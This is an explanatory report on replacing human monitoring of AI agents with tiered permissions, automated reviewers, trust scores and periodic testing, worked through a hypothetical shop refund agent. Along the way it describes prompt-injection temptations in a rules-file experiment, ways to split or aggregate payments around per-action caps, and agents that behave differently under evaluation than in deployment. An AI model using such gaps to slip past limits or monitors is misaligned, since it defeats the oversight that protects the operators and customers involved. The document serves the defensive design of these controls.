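# Replacing human monitoring of AI agents with graded permissions and regular evaluation

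## What human monitoring does, and what is proposed in its place

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running commands or sending messages. A system that looks up a customer's order, checks the returns policy and issues a refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus definition and instead lists common features of agents, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps.

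The usual safeguard is a person who approves an agent's actions or watches it work. Agents now take more actions than people can read, so developers and officials propose relying less on people and more on limits to what an agent may do without asking, software that checks its actions, and regular tests.

### A refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a refund agent with three tools: one reads orders, one refunds customers' cards, and one sends messages. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the order, checks the date against the returns policy, refunds $38 and writes to confirm. If the customer has to send the goods back first, the refund agent hands that part to a second agent, which books a courier and reports when the parcel arrives. The shop then has a multi-agent system, meaning several AI agents that divide a task, exchange messages or share an environment.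 OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a similar order agent, with tools for tracking orders and starting refunds, and a "handoff" that passes a conversation from one agent to another.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps without a person). An agent that can only read orders, but does so all night without being asked, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. One that can pay any sum, but must ask every time, has a large action-space and little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, draws nearly the same distinction and treats autonomy as something developers choose in levels. It adds that the "user" who sets an agent to work may be another agent. The refund agent, for example, is the courier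 agent's user, so approval by the user does not always mean approval by a person.

### The monitor's five jobs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Human monitoring is the narrower practice of having a person approve an agent's actions beforehand, or watch them as they happen with the power to stop them. That person does several jobs at once.

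A person monitoring an agent can prevent a bad action, as when the agent proposes to pay $380 on a $38 order and a clerk refuses before any money moves. Noticing an error is separate from preventing it, because the clerk may spot the error only when the payment appears on a list. The clerk can then stop the agent, for example by freezing the payment tool before the agent repeats the mistake on the next forty orders. Correcting the error means repairing the damage by getting the money back, and removing the cause by rewriting the instruction that the agent misapplied. Somebody also has to answer for the result to the customer, the finance director, and possibly a court.

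A person can have the title of overseer but do very little overseeing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" is not a binary safeguard, and that evaluators should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery instead of checking that an approval button exists. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

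Unlike the other jobs in the list, answering for the result doesn't require watching anything. A director answers for refunds she never sees. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds on this point and defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organization is willing to assume. The danger is that accountability falls on the last person to click "approve". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses a legal scholar's term, "liability sponge", for an overseer who absorbs the blame for failures that he or she could not realistically have prevented. A clerk who approves four hundred actions a day could well be one. So could an ordinary customer of an AI product, since agents commonly ask their own users for approval, which makes the user the overseer as well.

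### Before, during and after

With approval before an action, the agent waits for a person's decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the sequence: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes according to it. With live watching, the agent does not wait, but a person sees its actions as they happen and can interrupt. With review afterwards, someone reads the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and actions, once the work is over. This is a kind of oversight, but it is not human monitoring in the sense above, because the reader can no longer stop anything.

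How much that matters depends on whether the shop can undo the action. It can sometimes recover a refund, but it cannot unsend an email to ten thousand customers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases and the release of code to live systems as irreversible. It argues that reviewing these actions afterwards is insufficient where their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent that asks for approval after taking an irreversible action has only notified someone of it.

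People also oversee an agent before it starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of software developers, describes two such activities, configuring the agent's limits and planning the task with it, and distinguishes them from real-time monitoring and later review. Writing a permission rule is therefore a form of human oversight, but the person who wrote the rule will not be there when the agent meets a case they did not expect.

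The word "unmonitored" is therefore ambiguous. It can describe an agent that never asks for approval while an operator watches a live feed, one that works overnight and has its trace read the next morning, or one whose traces nobody reads. IMDA calls its loosest arrangement "Agent operates, human observes", yet it requires no approval during the task, and a human may review the work only in a later audit. A claim that an agent ran safely without monitoring means little unless the reader knows which kind of human attention was missing.

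### Three substitutes

Graded permissions sort actions or agents into tiers, each with its own limit on what an agent may do without asking. The shop might let its agent read any order, pay up to $50 alone, pay up to $500 with a person's approval, and never pay more than $500. OpenAI suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. These factors give a rough estimate of the blast radius, meaning how much damage an action can do if it goes wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve".

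Such limits work best when software outside the agent enforces them. IMDA prefers blocking a tool at the tool layer to instructing an agent not to use it, especially for riskier actions. An agent can disregard an instruction to stay within the $50 limit, but it can't overspend if the payment system rejects anything larger. A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole working environment, using software outside the agent to restrict what it can reach.

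The $50-to-$500 tier still involves a person. Most tiered schemes depend on escalation, in which the agent or an automated check passes a decision to a person. These schemes limit how often they use human approval, but they replace it only in the tiers where the agent acts alone.

Automated review replaces the human approver with a separate model, the automated reviewer, which allows or blocks each proposed action. It can consider information that a spending cap doesn't take into account, such as the fact that the customer's photograph shows a different kettle. IMDA recommends model-based safeguards for such cases, where fixed rules can't easily define the risk. The reviewer makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized actions that it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. A shop can usually lower one rate by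 accepting an increase in the other.

Automated checks can also come too late. By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs its checks alongside the agent and raises an error when one fails. A check that takes two seconds can't stop a payment that clears in one. For high-risk tools, OpenAI's advice includes pausing the agent until the check is complete.

Periodic evaluation means testing an agent, or auditing a sample of its past work, at set intervals instead of watching it continuously. Each month the shop might run its agent through 300 prepared complaints, some of them fraudulent, while an accountant checks 200 of the previous month's refunds. The shop then widens the agent's permissions after good results (promotion) or narrows them after bad ones (demotion). This affects later payments, but it doesn't intervene in a payment as it happens.

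Real schemes combine these mechanisms. AWS places an automated filter before human escalation and keeps it separate from the tiers. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) combines tiers with evaluation. Its scheme counts how many of an agent's outputs in a given window needed human correction and records an explicit human authorization alongside that count. At the lower tiers, a person reviews or approves every output, so corrections are easy to count. At the top tier, people step in only for exceptions, so the record that promotion was based on no longer accumulates in the same form. From then on, the scheme relies on continuous monitoring and checks for drift.

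Assuming that each mechanism works as its designers intend, the monitor's jobs divide roughly like this:

| Job | Fixed permission tiers | Automated review of each action | Periodic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a bad action | Yes, if a rule covers it | Yes, if the reviewer recognizes it in time | Only indirectly, through tighter permissions later |
| Noticing one | Only attempts that hit a limit | Yes, mostly one action at a time | Yes, after a delay |
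| Stopping it | Yes, at the limit | Yes, by blocking it or halting the run | No |
| Correcting the agent | No | Partly, by returning a reason for the refusal | Supplies the findings; people make the changes |
| Answering for the result | No | No | No, though it leaves records |

Showing that a measure in one column works does not show that the measures in the other columns work. If an automated reviewer catches nearly every fraudulent refund in a test, that result does not establish whether $50 is a sensible cap or whether a monthly audit is frequent enough. The cap would still limit the size of each payment if the reviewer were useless, and a year of clean audits would not block any payment.

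### The case for substitution, and the case against

The first argument for replacing human monitoring is volume. If the shop's agent handles 5,000 requests a day and takes six actions on each, approving every action at ten seconds apiece takes 83 hours a day, the full-time work of more than ten clerks. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Waiting for a clerk also slows the agent down, which removes much of its usefulness. People who face a stream of prompts tend to stop reading them, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that frequent or rushed requests degrade the quality of review. Automated controls should therefore be compared with the review that a tired clerk actually gives. A spending cap works the same way on the last request of the day as on the first, and if software takes the routine cases, the clerk may have some attention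 left for the unusual ones.

The case against replacing human monitoring rests on failures that are rare, new or slow to develop. A rare failure may not occur among 300 test complaints. A new one matches no rule because the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate it. Dhanorkar and colleagues make this objection to automated safety methods in general, which they say "remain limited by the scenarios and incentives they encode". They add that agents may behave differently in deployment than in evaluation.

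Slow failures are harder to see. For example, a group of customers might discover that a complaint about a cracked kettle under $50 always gets a refund. Each refund is within the tier and looks reasonable to a reviewer that sees only that refund, and the next audit is three weeks away. Those three weeks are the exposure window, the time between the start of a failure and its detection. Using two agents also makes coordination failures possible. These are bad joint results that arise from how agents share information, divide work or settle disagreements. For example, the courier agent reports that it has printed a return label, the refund agent treats this as proof that the parcel has arrived, and the shop pays for goods it never gets back.

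It is unclear whether a person would have caught either of these. A clerk might notice that this is the ninth cracked kettle that morning, but might not if they see one request at a time, among hundreds. The case for human monitoring assumes that people do catch problems nobody wrote down in advance. Those who would replace it have to assume that the most important failures will resemble the ones designers foresaw, or at least stay small until the next audit. Neither assumption follows from the design of the mechanisms. A middle position is that people should concentrate on decision boundaries and anomalies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds examples that suggest this, but adds that they do not establish the right threshold, especially when one operator supervises many agents at once.

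### Kinds of evidence

Benchmark tests measure an automated reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates by giving it a set of actions with known right answers. They don't measure how often such actions come up in real work. Experiments with human reviewers can compare people with software on the same cases, if the researchers plant bad actions among good ones. But these experiments are artificial, because volunteers in a one-hour study aren't in the same position as a clerk who has been doing the job for months. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a workplace version, in which the company adds materially incorrect but harmless proposals to the approval queue, blocks them before they take effect, and records whether the reviewers object.

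Usage data come from real work and cover far more cases. They can show how often people approve, edit, reject or interrupt, but a high approval rate is equally consistent with a careless reviewer and an excellent agent. Interviews can show what people think they are doing, but not how often they do it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, and present their account as only exploratory.

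Researchers can read the traces of agent teams and classify what went wrong, which shows how teams fail but not whether a monitor would have helped. Controlled experiments can vary one feature of a team and hold the rest constant. Field trials test agents in live settings, but usually with few agents and for a short time. An incident report proves that a failure can happen, but it can't show how often, because nobody counts the days without incidents. Expert guidance and law record what informed people recommend or require, but they don't measure what works.

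Most of the measured results concern automated review of each action, probably because it is the easiest of the three to score. The reviewer returns a yes or a no, and a researcher can mark it right or wrong. To test whether a $50 cap or a monthly audit can replace a clerk, a researcher would have to run the shop under each arrangement long enough to compare the results.

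## How graded permission schemes work

A permission scheme can grade agents or actions. A shop that grades its agents may give a proven refund agent more permissions than a new one. If it grades actions instead, any agent may read an order, but emailing every customer requires a signature. Many designs combine the two and add rules for moving agents between tiers.

### Grading the agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent by the part its user plays. Applied to the refund agent, its five levels look like this:

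| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the complaint and asks the agent for a summary or a draft reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk's opinion, for example on whether a photograph shows real damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or an action that needs a signature |
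| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything, and the clerk can only read the log or press an emergency stop |

The levels measure an agent's autonomy but not its action-space, so a level 4 agent with access to the shop's bank account could do more damage than a level 5 agent that only sorts complaints. Another weakness is that a level 4 agent has to recognize which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about, which the essay lists as an open question. If the agent mistakes a doubtful $400 refund for a routine one, the approver won't hear about it.

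The essay proposes autonomy certificates to make the levels binding. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

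The essay also sketches a method for finding an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help and class it as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass rate. If it falls short, they repeat the tasks with a helper who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The level assigned depends heavily on the tasks. An agent that asks for approval only above $500 would complete a test made up of $40 refunds unaided, so the testers would class it with agents that never ask. The pass rate also measures completed tasks, which makes it a poor measure of harm avoided. Both ideas are proposals, and the essay reports no trial of either.

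A certificate sets an upper limit, but a company still has to decide how much of an agent's ability to use. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by a group at ExxonMobil, separates that decision from the assessment of what the agent can do. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from C1 (it recognizes patterns when someone calls it) to C5 (it can run a whole operation). This rating determines the highest level of autonomy they may allow, on a parallel scale from A1 to A5. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person directs every task, the system needs a redesign.

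At A3, a person supervises the agent, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4, people set the goal and limits beforehand but don't approve individual steps, so a badly specified goal becomes the more likely source of failure. The group expects most applications to stay at A3 or below.

ExxonMobil describes two deployed systems that it keeps one level below what they could do. One repairs gaps in drilling sensor data and could do so entirely by itself (C4), but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil and gas field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3) but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment after installing it down a well. These cases show that a company can use the framework to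 restrain its own systems. Whether the restraint prevented harm is unknown because the paper gives no error counts or comparison with systems running at their full capability.

### Grading the action

A scheme that grades actions ranks them by the damage a mistake would do. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone. It may take medium-risk actions while an operator is aware of them, and it needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the request should pass to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. A business has to choose that default for each kind of action, because waiting is safe for a refund but dangerous when a thief is using a customer's account and the agent has asked to freeze it.

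A mistake can only be reversed if somebody notices it in time. ExxonMobil justifies A3 for its sensor-data system partly by saying that the repairs are reversible, but also warns in the same paper that an unsupervised job could cause "silent data-quality regressions". The shop can cancel a wrong discount code the same afternoon, but if nobody notices it for a month, customers will already have used it.

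Blast radius often depends more on the details of a request than on the tool. The same email tool can reach one customer or ten thousand, so the software has to check the number of recipients as well as the tool. Sensitivity covers a danger that the other two factors don't. An agent that reads every order changes nothing, but it has collected the home addresses of all the shop's customers. A command that does several things, such as paying a refund and emailing the customer, belongs in the strictest tier that any of its parts would need.

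AWS offers its tiers as guidance and reports no test of them. The obvious gap is that permissions don't depend on the agent's record, so an agent that has mishandled forty refunds this morning has the same permissions as one that has made no mistakes all year.

### Promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* tracks each of an agent's skills separately, so the refund agent might be trusted to write apologies while still a beginner at judging damage claims. In the lowest tier, the agent only studies how people do the work. A person can then admit it to a sandbox tier, where it drafts refunds that have no effect and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the next tier, each draft takes effect only if a person approves it. In the top tier, the agent acts alone, and people step in only for exceptions.

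From the sandbox upwards, promotion depends on a correction rate. The scheme takes a window W of consecutive outputs and gives each output x a mark c(x), which is 1 if a person had to correct it and 0 otherwise. The rate is the average mark:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x), summed over every x in W

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window. If a clerk corrects 4 drafts out of 100, ρ is 0.04. The agent qualifies for promotion only if ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit. If the shop has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person then has to record an authorization, because the agent can't promote itself. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the refund agent's last four rates were 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04. The agent qualifies, and its manager decides whether to authorize the promotion.

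An agent that needed no corrections in any of the four windows would fail the requirement to improve, because its correction rate could not fall any further. A shop that followed the formula literally would hold back its best agent, so it would need an exception for rates that are already very low.

Because a low rate may also reflect careless reviewing, the paper recommends monitoring the reviewers too, with occasional planted test cases.

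The system automatically moves a skill down a tier when the correction rate rises above a set limit, or when the agent's cases become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible for a refund agent, because a mistaken demotion takes some of a clerk's time, while a mistaken promotion loses money.

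In the top tier, people no longer review every output, so continuous monitoring by software replaces the correction rate. The software scores outputs on six qualities, such as whether they stick to approved sources and whether they suggest a realistic next step, and flags any score that falls too far. The response depends on the cause. If the agent has become worse, the system rolls it back and people review more of its work. If the expert it imitates has changed methods, the agent needs new examples. If the scoring criteria have changed, earlier scores need recalculating. The top tier therefore replaces human monitoring with constant software monitoring rather than with monthly tests.

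The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model grading another's answers. The average grade was 0.717 when the system only retrieved documents and 0.957 after it had absorbed an expert's methods. The grade fell to 0.930 when new topics were introduced and returned to 0.957 after a change of technique. These figures compare versions of the same system and have no confidence intervals. The pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, and no version had a person monitoring an agent at work.

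AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from August 2026, replaces the correction rate with a trust score from 0 to 100, calculated over the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier (0 to 40), where it can only read and list. At a score of 41 it can write, with human approval for high-risk operations. At 71 it can execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review. At 91 it has full access, and people only audit its work afterwards.

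To enter a tier, an agent must score at least 5 points above the bottom of that tier's range for the whole window. It leaves the tier when its score falls to the bottom of the range. An agent therefore enters the third tier at 76 and leaves it at 71. This gap keeps small changes in its score from repeatedly moving it between the second and third tiers.

A weighted average can hide a low safety score. An agent that scores 40 for safety and full marks for everything else still averages 88, which would put it in the tier that AWS labels "trusted". AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it. Operators' rejections also cap the safety score, so an agent that has 30% of its proposed actions rejected can't score above 70. Like the correction rate, this signal becomes less informative in the top tier, where operators no longer approve actions.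 AWS partly makes up for that by mixing a few invented cases into live traffic and checking whether the agent makes the right tool calls in the right order. Changes to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools also trigger tests, and one unauthorized tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release.

Fifty actions may be a very short record. A refund agent that takes 30,000 actions a day completes fifty in under two and a half minutes, which is too short to show the "sustained" performance that AWS asks for. A busy shop would want a longer window, but neither scheme settles the statistical question of how many clean trials justify a promotion. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a human signature for promotion, which AWS's rules don't mention. AWS describes the design without giving results, so there is no evidence yet that its agents do less harm than agents with fixed permissions or agents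 that a clerk supervises.

### Evidence that no longer applies

An agent's record can go out of date before the agent makes a single mistake. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should keep a permission only as long as the evidence behind it still holds. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it passes two tests:

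Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Validity concerns the evidence itself, for example whether a test report is genuine and has not expired. Applicability depends on whether the present situation Xₜ, which includes the agent and its surroundings, still matches the conditions under which the evidence was gathered. The system works out which claims the valid and applicable evidence supports, and a policy turns those claims into permissions, up to a limit set by the agent's owner.

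Suppose the refund agent earned its permissions on kitchen goods and the shop starts selling jewelry. The old test report is still genuine, but it doesn't cover damaged necklaces. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent would lose the right to pay jewelry claims on its own before it had mishandled any, whereas a correction rate would show the problem only after several mistakes.

The scheme also invalidates approvals that predate a change in an agent's permissions. Each change raises a version number, and each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. If an order is approved under version 41 and the permissions shrink while it waits in a queue, the gateway rejects the order because the current version is 42. The agent then has to request approval again.

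Shajari ran 48 scenario tests with a trading agent and a simulated broker. In one scenario, the model behind the agent changed, and the system reduced the agent's authority. In another, the market moved outside the conditions covered by earlier evaluations, and the agent lost authority until the market returned to normal. The system also ignored changes that were irrelevant to permissions and stopped an outdated order before it reached the broker. These tests checked whether the software's decisions followed its own rules. Shajari did not compare the scheme with a simpler one or with a human monitor, and did not test gradual promotion.

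The scheme can respond only to changes that it detects and that someone has linked to a permission. If the shop never recorded that the tests covered only kitchen goods, the scheme would not respond when jewelry arrived.

### Instructed limits and enforced limits

Tiers work best when software outside the agent enforces them, because an agent can disregard an instruction. The refund agent might misread a $500 limit written in its instructions, lose track of it in a long task, or follow a message from a customer posing as the finance director.

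AWS uses both kinds of control in its design. Quick checks inside the agent's process look for known attack phrases, passwords and destructive commands, but AWS treats them only as a first filter. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the firm limit. It blocks anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that allow it. It also hides forbidden tools from the agent's list, and in an emergency operators can block every tool call within seconds. These controls protect the shop only if every route to the money goes through the gateway, because a second payment tool that someone forgot to connect would have no limit.

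In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to measure the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. He gave a one-page rules file to four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) and turned off the vendors' permission prompts. He also tested three of the agents with four temptations: a blocked service with a forbidden alternative route, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. For the first three temptations, he built a gate that blocked a fixed list of requests.

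The study can't show whether the rules file restrains agents. Dhuri meant to run the agents without the gate, both with and without the file, but an error in his script put all those runs behind the gate wherever a gate existed. He also completed only 15 runs per condition at each temptation, short of the 20 he had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all five, which follows from how he built it. Agents did run ungated with a neutral file that contained no relevant rules. In 7 of those 45 runs, a request of the forbidden kind reached the service, which itself refused it in 3. This suggests that the gate had something to block, but it doesn't show what the rules file would have done in the gate's place.

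A more informative side result came from ordinary programming tasks, where Codex CLI passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Under the file's rules, agents had to do exactly what each task asked, but also require a special key on any request that a client might repeat, so that a repeat would not take effect twice. On some tasks these rules conflicted, and Codex CLI added the key though the task hadn't asked for it, while the other agents mostly kept to the task. Each agent ran once per task, and the drop came from 6 of 12 code repositories, so its size is uncertain. Still, the agents applied the same file differently, whereas a spending cap in a payment system limits every agent in the same way.

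The argument for enforced limits therefore rests mainly on how they work, and this experiment adds little to it. Enforced limits also can't cover every rule that an instruction can. Dhuri could build his gate because he could list the forbidden requests in advance. The shop can write an instruction to "refund only customers who are telling the truth", but it can't build that rule into a gate of this kind.

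### Limits that count totals

Suppose the refund agent has been promoted and may now pay refunds of up to $500 on its own. If it then pays forty refunds of $480, every payment passes the check, but the shop loses $19,200. A customer can also get around the limit by splitting a $960 claim into two requests for $480.

The shop therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single payments. It could cap refunds per order at the price the customer paid, and also cap total refunds per customer per month and for the whole shop per day. Without the shop-wide cap, ten copies of the agent with a $2,000 allowance each could spend $20,000 between them. If a daily allowance resets at midnight, an agent can spend it twice in a few minutes, so a rolling 24-hour total is safer. If somebody thinks to count refunds by product, the count might also expose customers who have discovered that complaints about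 cracked kettles always succeed.

A cap on a single payment can be checked from that payment's details, but a limit on total spending also requires a reliable record of earlier payments. If $600 remains for the day and two copies of the agent check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for a $480 refund, and together they spend $960. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve the money before it approves the refund. Shajari points to the Agent Action Decision Protocol, a draft internet protocol that checks individual actions against changing budgets and reservations. It is an individual proposal, not a standard. The published accounts of AWS's design and *The Digital Apprentice* do not describe limits on total spending, and Shajari's tests did not examine whether such a limit would stop a series of small losses.

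### Delegated permissions

When one agent hands work to another, the shop has to decide whose permissions apply. Suppose the refund agent is in AWS's third tier and the courier agent is in the second, where a person approves high-risk operations. The courier agent asks the refund agent to pay a customer $300. If only the refund agent's tier counts, the payment avoids the approval the courier agent would have needed. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. The payment then counts as second-tier, so a person has to approve it if the shop classes it as high-risk.

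A tier number doesn't fully describe what an agent may do. The refund agent can pay customers but can't book couriers, and the courier agent can do the reverse, so neither has more authority than the other. Shajari allows for this by giving authority several dimensions, such as actions, resources and spending limits. One agent's authority counts as no greater than another's only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. For the shop, this suggests having agents delegate narrow tasks instead of general powers. The refund agent might be allowed to order one collection for each return it accepts. The courier agent would then get permission to have one parcel collected by Friday for at most $15, but not to pass the job on.

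When an agent delegates part of its budget, its own balance must also fall by that amount. If the refund agent has $2,000 for the day and gives $500 to another agent, it must keep only $1,500, or the two could spend $2,500 between them. Delegated permissions should also end when the original permission does. Shajari's version numbers could enforce this, since a gateway would reject a delegated job that carried an outdated number. Neither AWS nor Shajari reports a test of delegation.

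Even if each agent inherits the right permissions, the group may be able to do more than any of its members. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes ExxonMobil's sensor-data system, in which reviewers rated the individual agents C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents could find a gap, diagnose its cause and start the repair. Permissions can combine in the same way. An agent allowed to read customers' addresses and an agent allowed to email outsiders are each acceptable alone, but together they can leak the customer list. Shajari leaves such combinations to future work.

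## What regular evaluation can and cannot establish

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show how often it goes wrong within those limits. To estimate that, the shop regularly tests the agent on prepared complaints. How much a clean result proves can be partly calculated.

### The bound on a clean test

Let p be the unknown share of cases that the agent gets wrong. If the cases are independent of one another, the agent has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one of them right and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n right in a row. A high p makes a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the one for which

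(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
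| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AWS's trust score covers an agent's last 50 actions, and an agent that gets one action in 17 wrong could still complete 50 in a row without an error.

The bound is the highest rate that the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports such a bound for its own evaluator. The evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, and the paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% instead of claiming that the evaluator makes no such errors.

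In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) calculates how many trials a safety test needs to detect failures of different frequencies. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. The number rises to 2,995 for a failure rate of 0.1% and to 29,956 for 0.01%. Kaur argues that ordinary test sets therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass a 300-case test about 74% of the time.

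### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose a shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day. It has just passed all 300 cases in a test, each representing one action, and the next test is in 30 days. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, so the result is compatible with up to about 10 failures a day, or 300 before the next test. If 5% of the agent's actions are irreversible, and these are as likely to fail as the rest, about 15 of those 300 failures would involve irreversible actions.

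The assumption of an even spread matters a lot. Only about 15 of the 300 test cases would have involved an irreversible action, and 15 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The agent takes 1,500 irreversible actions in 30 days, so without the assumption the test would be compatible with up to about 270 irreversible failures in that period.

To show that the agent would fail less than once, on average, in those 30,000 actions, the shop would need to bound the agent's failure rate at 1 in 30,000. That takes about 90,000 trials without a failure, or 25 years of testing at 300 trials a month. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 142,000.

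### What permissions reduce and what testing reduces

Four factors determine how much goes wrong between the start of a failure and its detection:

expected harm = actions per day × harmful share × share the permissions let through × exposure window

This counts harmful actions, so a shop that wants a sum of money has to multiply by the average loss. In the example, 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 30 = 300. If spending caps and blocked tools stop 80% of the harmful actions, the third factor falls to 0.2 and the total to 60. (If the agent took its test with the permissions switched on, the measured 1% already includes their effect, and the third factor should stay at 1.)

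Permissions therefore mainly reduce the share of harmful actions that get through. A cap on the number of refunds per day also reduces the first factor, and a cap on their size reduces the average loss. More frequent evaluation shortens the exposure window, but only if the tests find the fault. A fault that begins at a random moment lasts half the interval on average if the next test is certain to catch it. If each test catches it with probability d, the average becomes

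exposure window = interval × (1/d − 1/2)

The result depends heavily on how rare the fault is. The table compares two ways of spending the same 300 test cases a month:

| Share of actions the fault spoils | 300 cases every 30 days | 10 cases every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 days | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 101 days | 100 days |

With monthly tests, the common fault spoils about 165 actions before the shop finds it. The rare one spoils about 100 because it goes undetected for much longer. Spreading the test cases over the month helps the shop find the common fault sooner, but only running more cases would help it find the rare one much sooner.

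Evaluation becomes monitoring when it is frequent enough to catch actions while the shop can still undo them. If card refunds leave the shop's account at midnight, and a clerk checks them all at 11 p.m. and can cancel any of them, the clerk is approving payments in a batch. This is human monitoring, and a person still has to do the work. If software does the check, it is automated review. An email takes effect at once, so periodic audits can't stop one, however frequent they are.

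Multiplying the factors also assumes that they don't affect each other. For example, the customers who use the cracked-kettle trick keep every claim under $50, so the permissions stop none of their claims. The same problem arises when several safeguards share a weakness. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an invented example of a care robot with three safety layers, which fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.04% of cases. The paper assumes a rate ten times higher, 0.4%, to allow for layers that share a language model.

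### Independent trials

Three hundred complaints may provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. If an employee writes 12 complaints and has a language model reword each into 25 versions, including the original, an agent that handles the original correctly will probably handle most of the other versions correctly too. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 complaints are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and, where the grouping is substantial, recommends also reporting a bound from a model that accounts for the groups directly.

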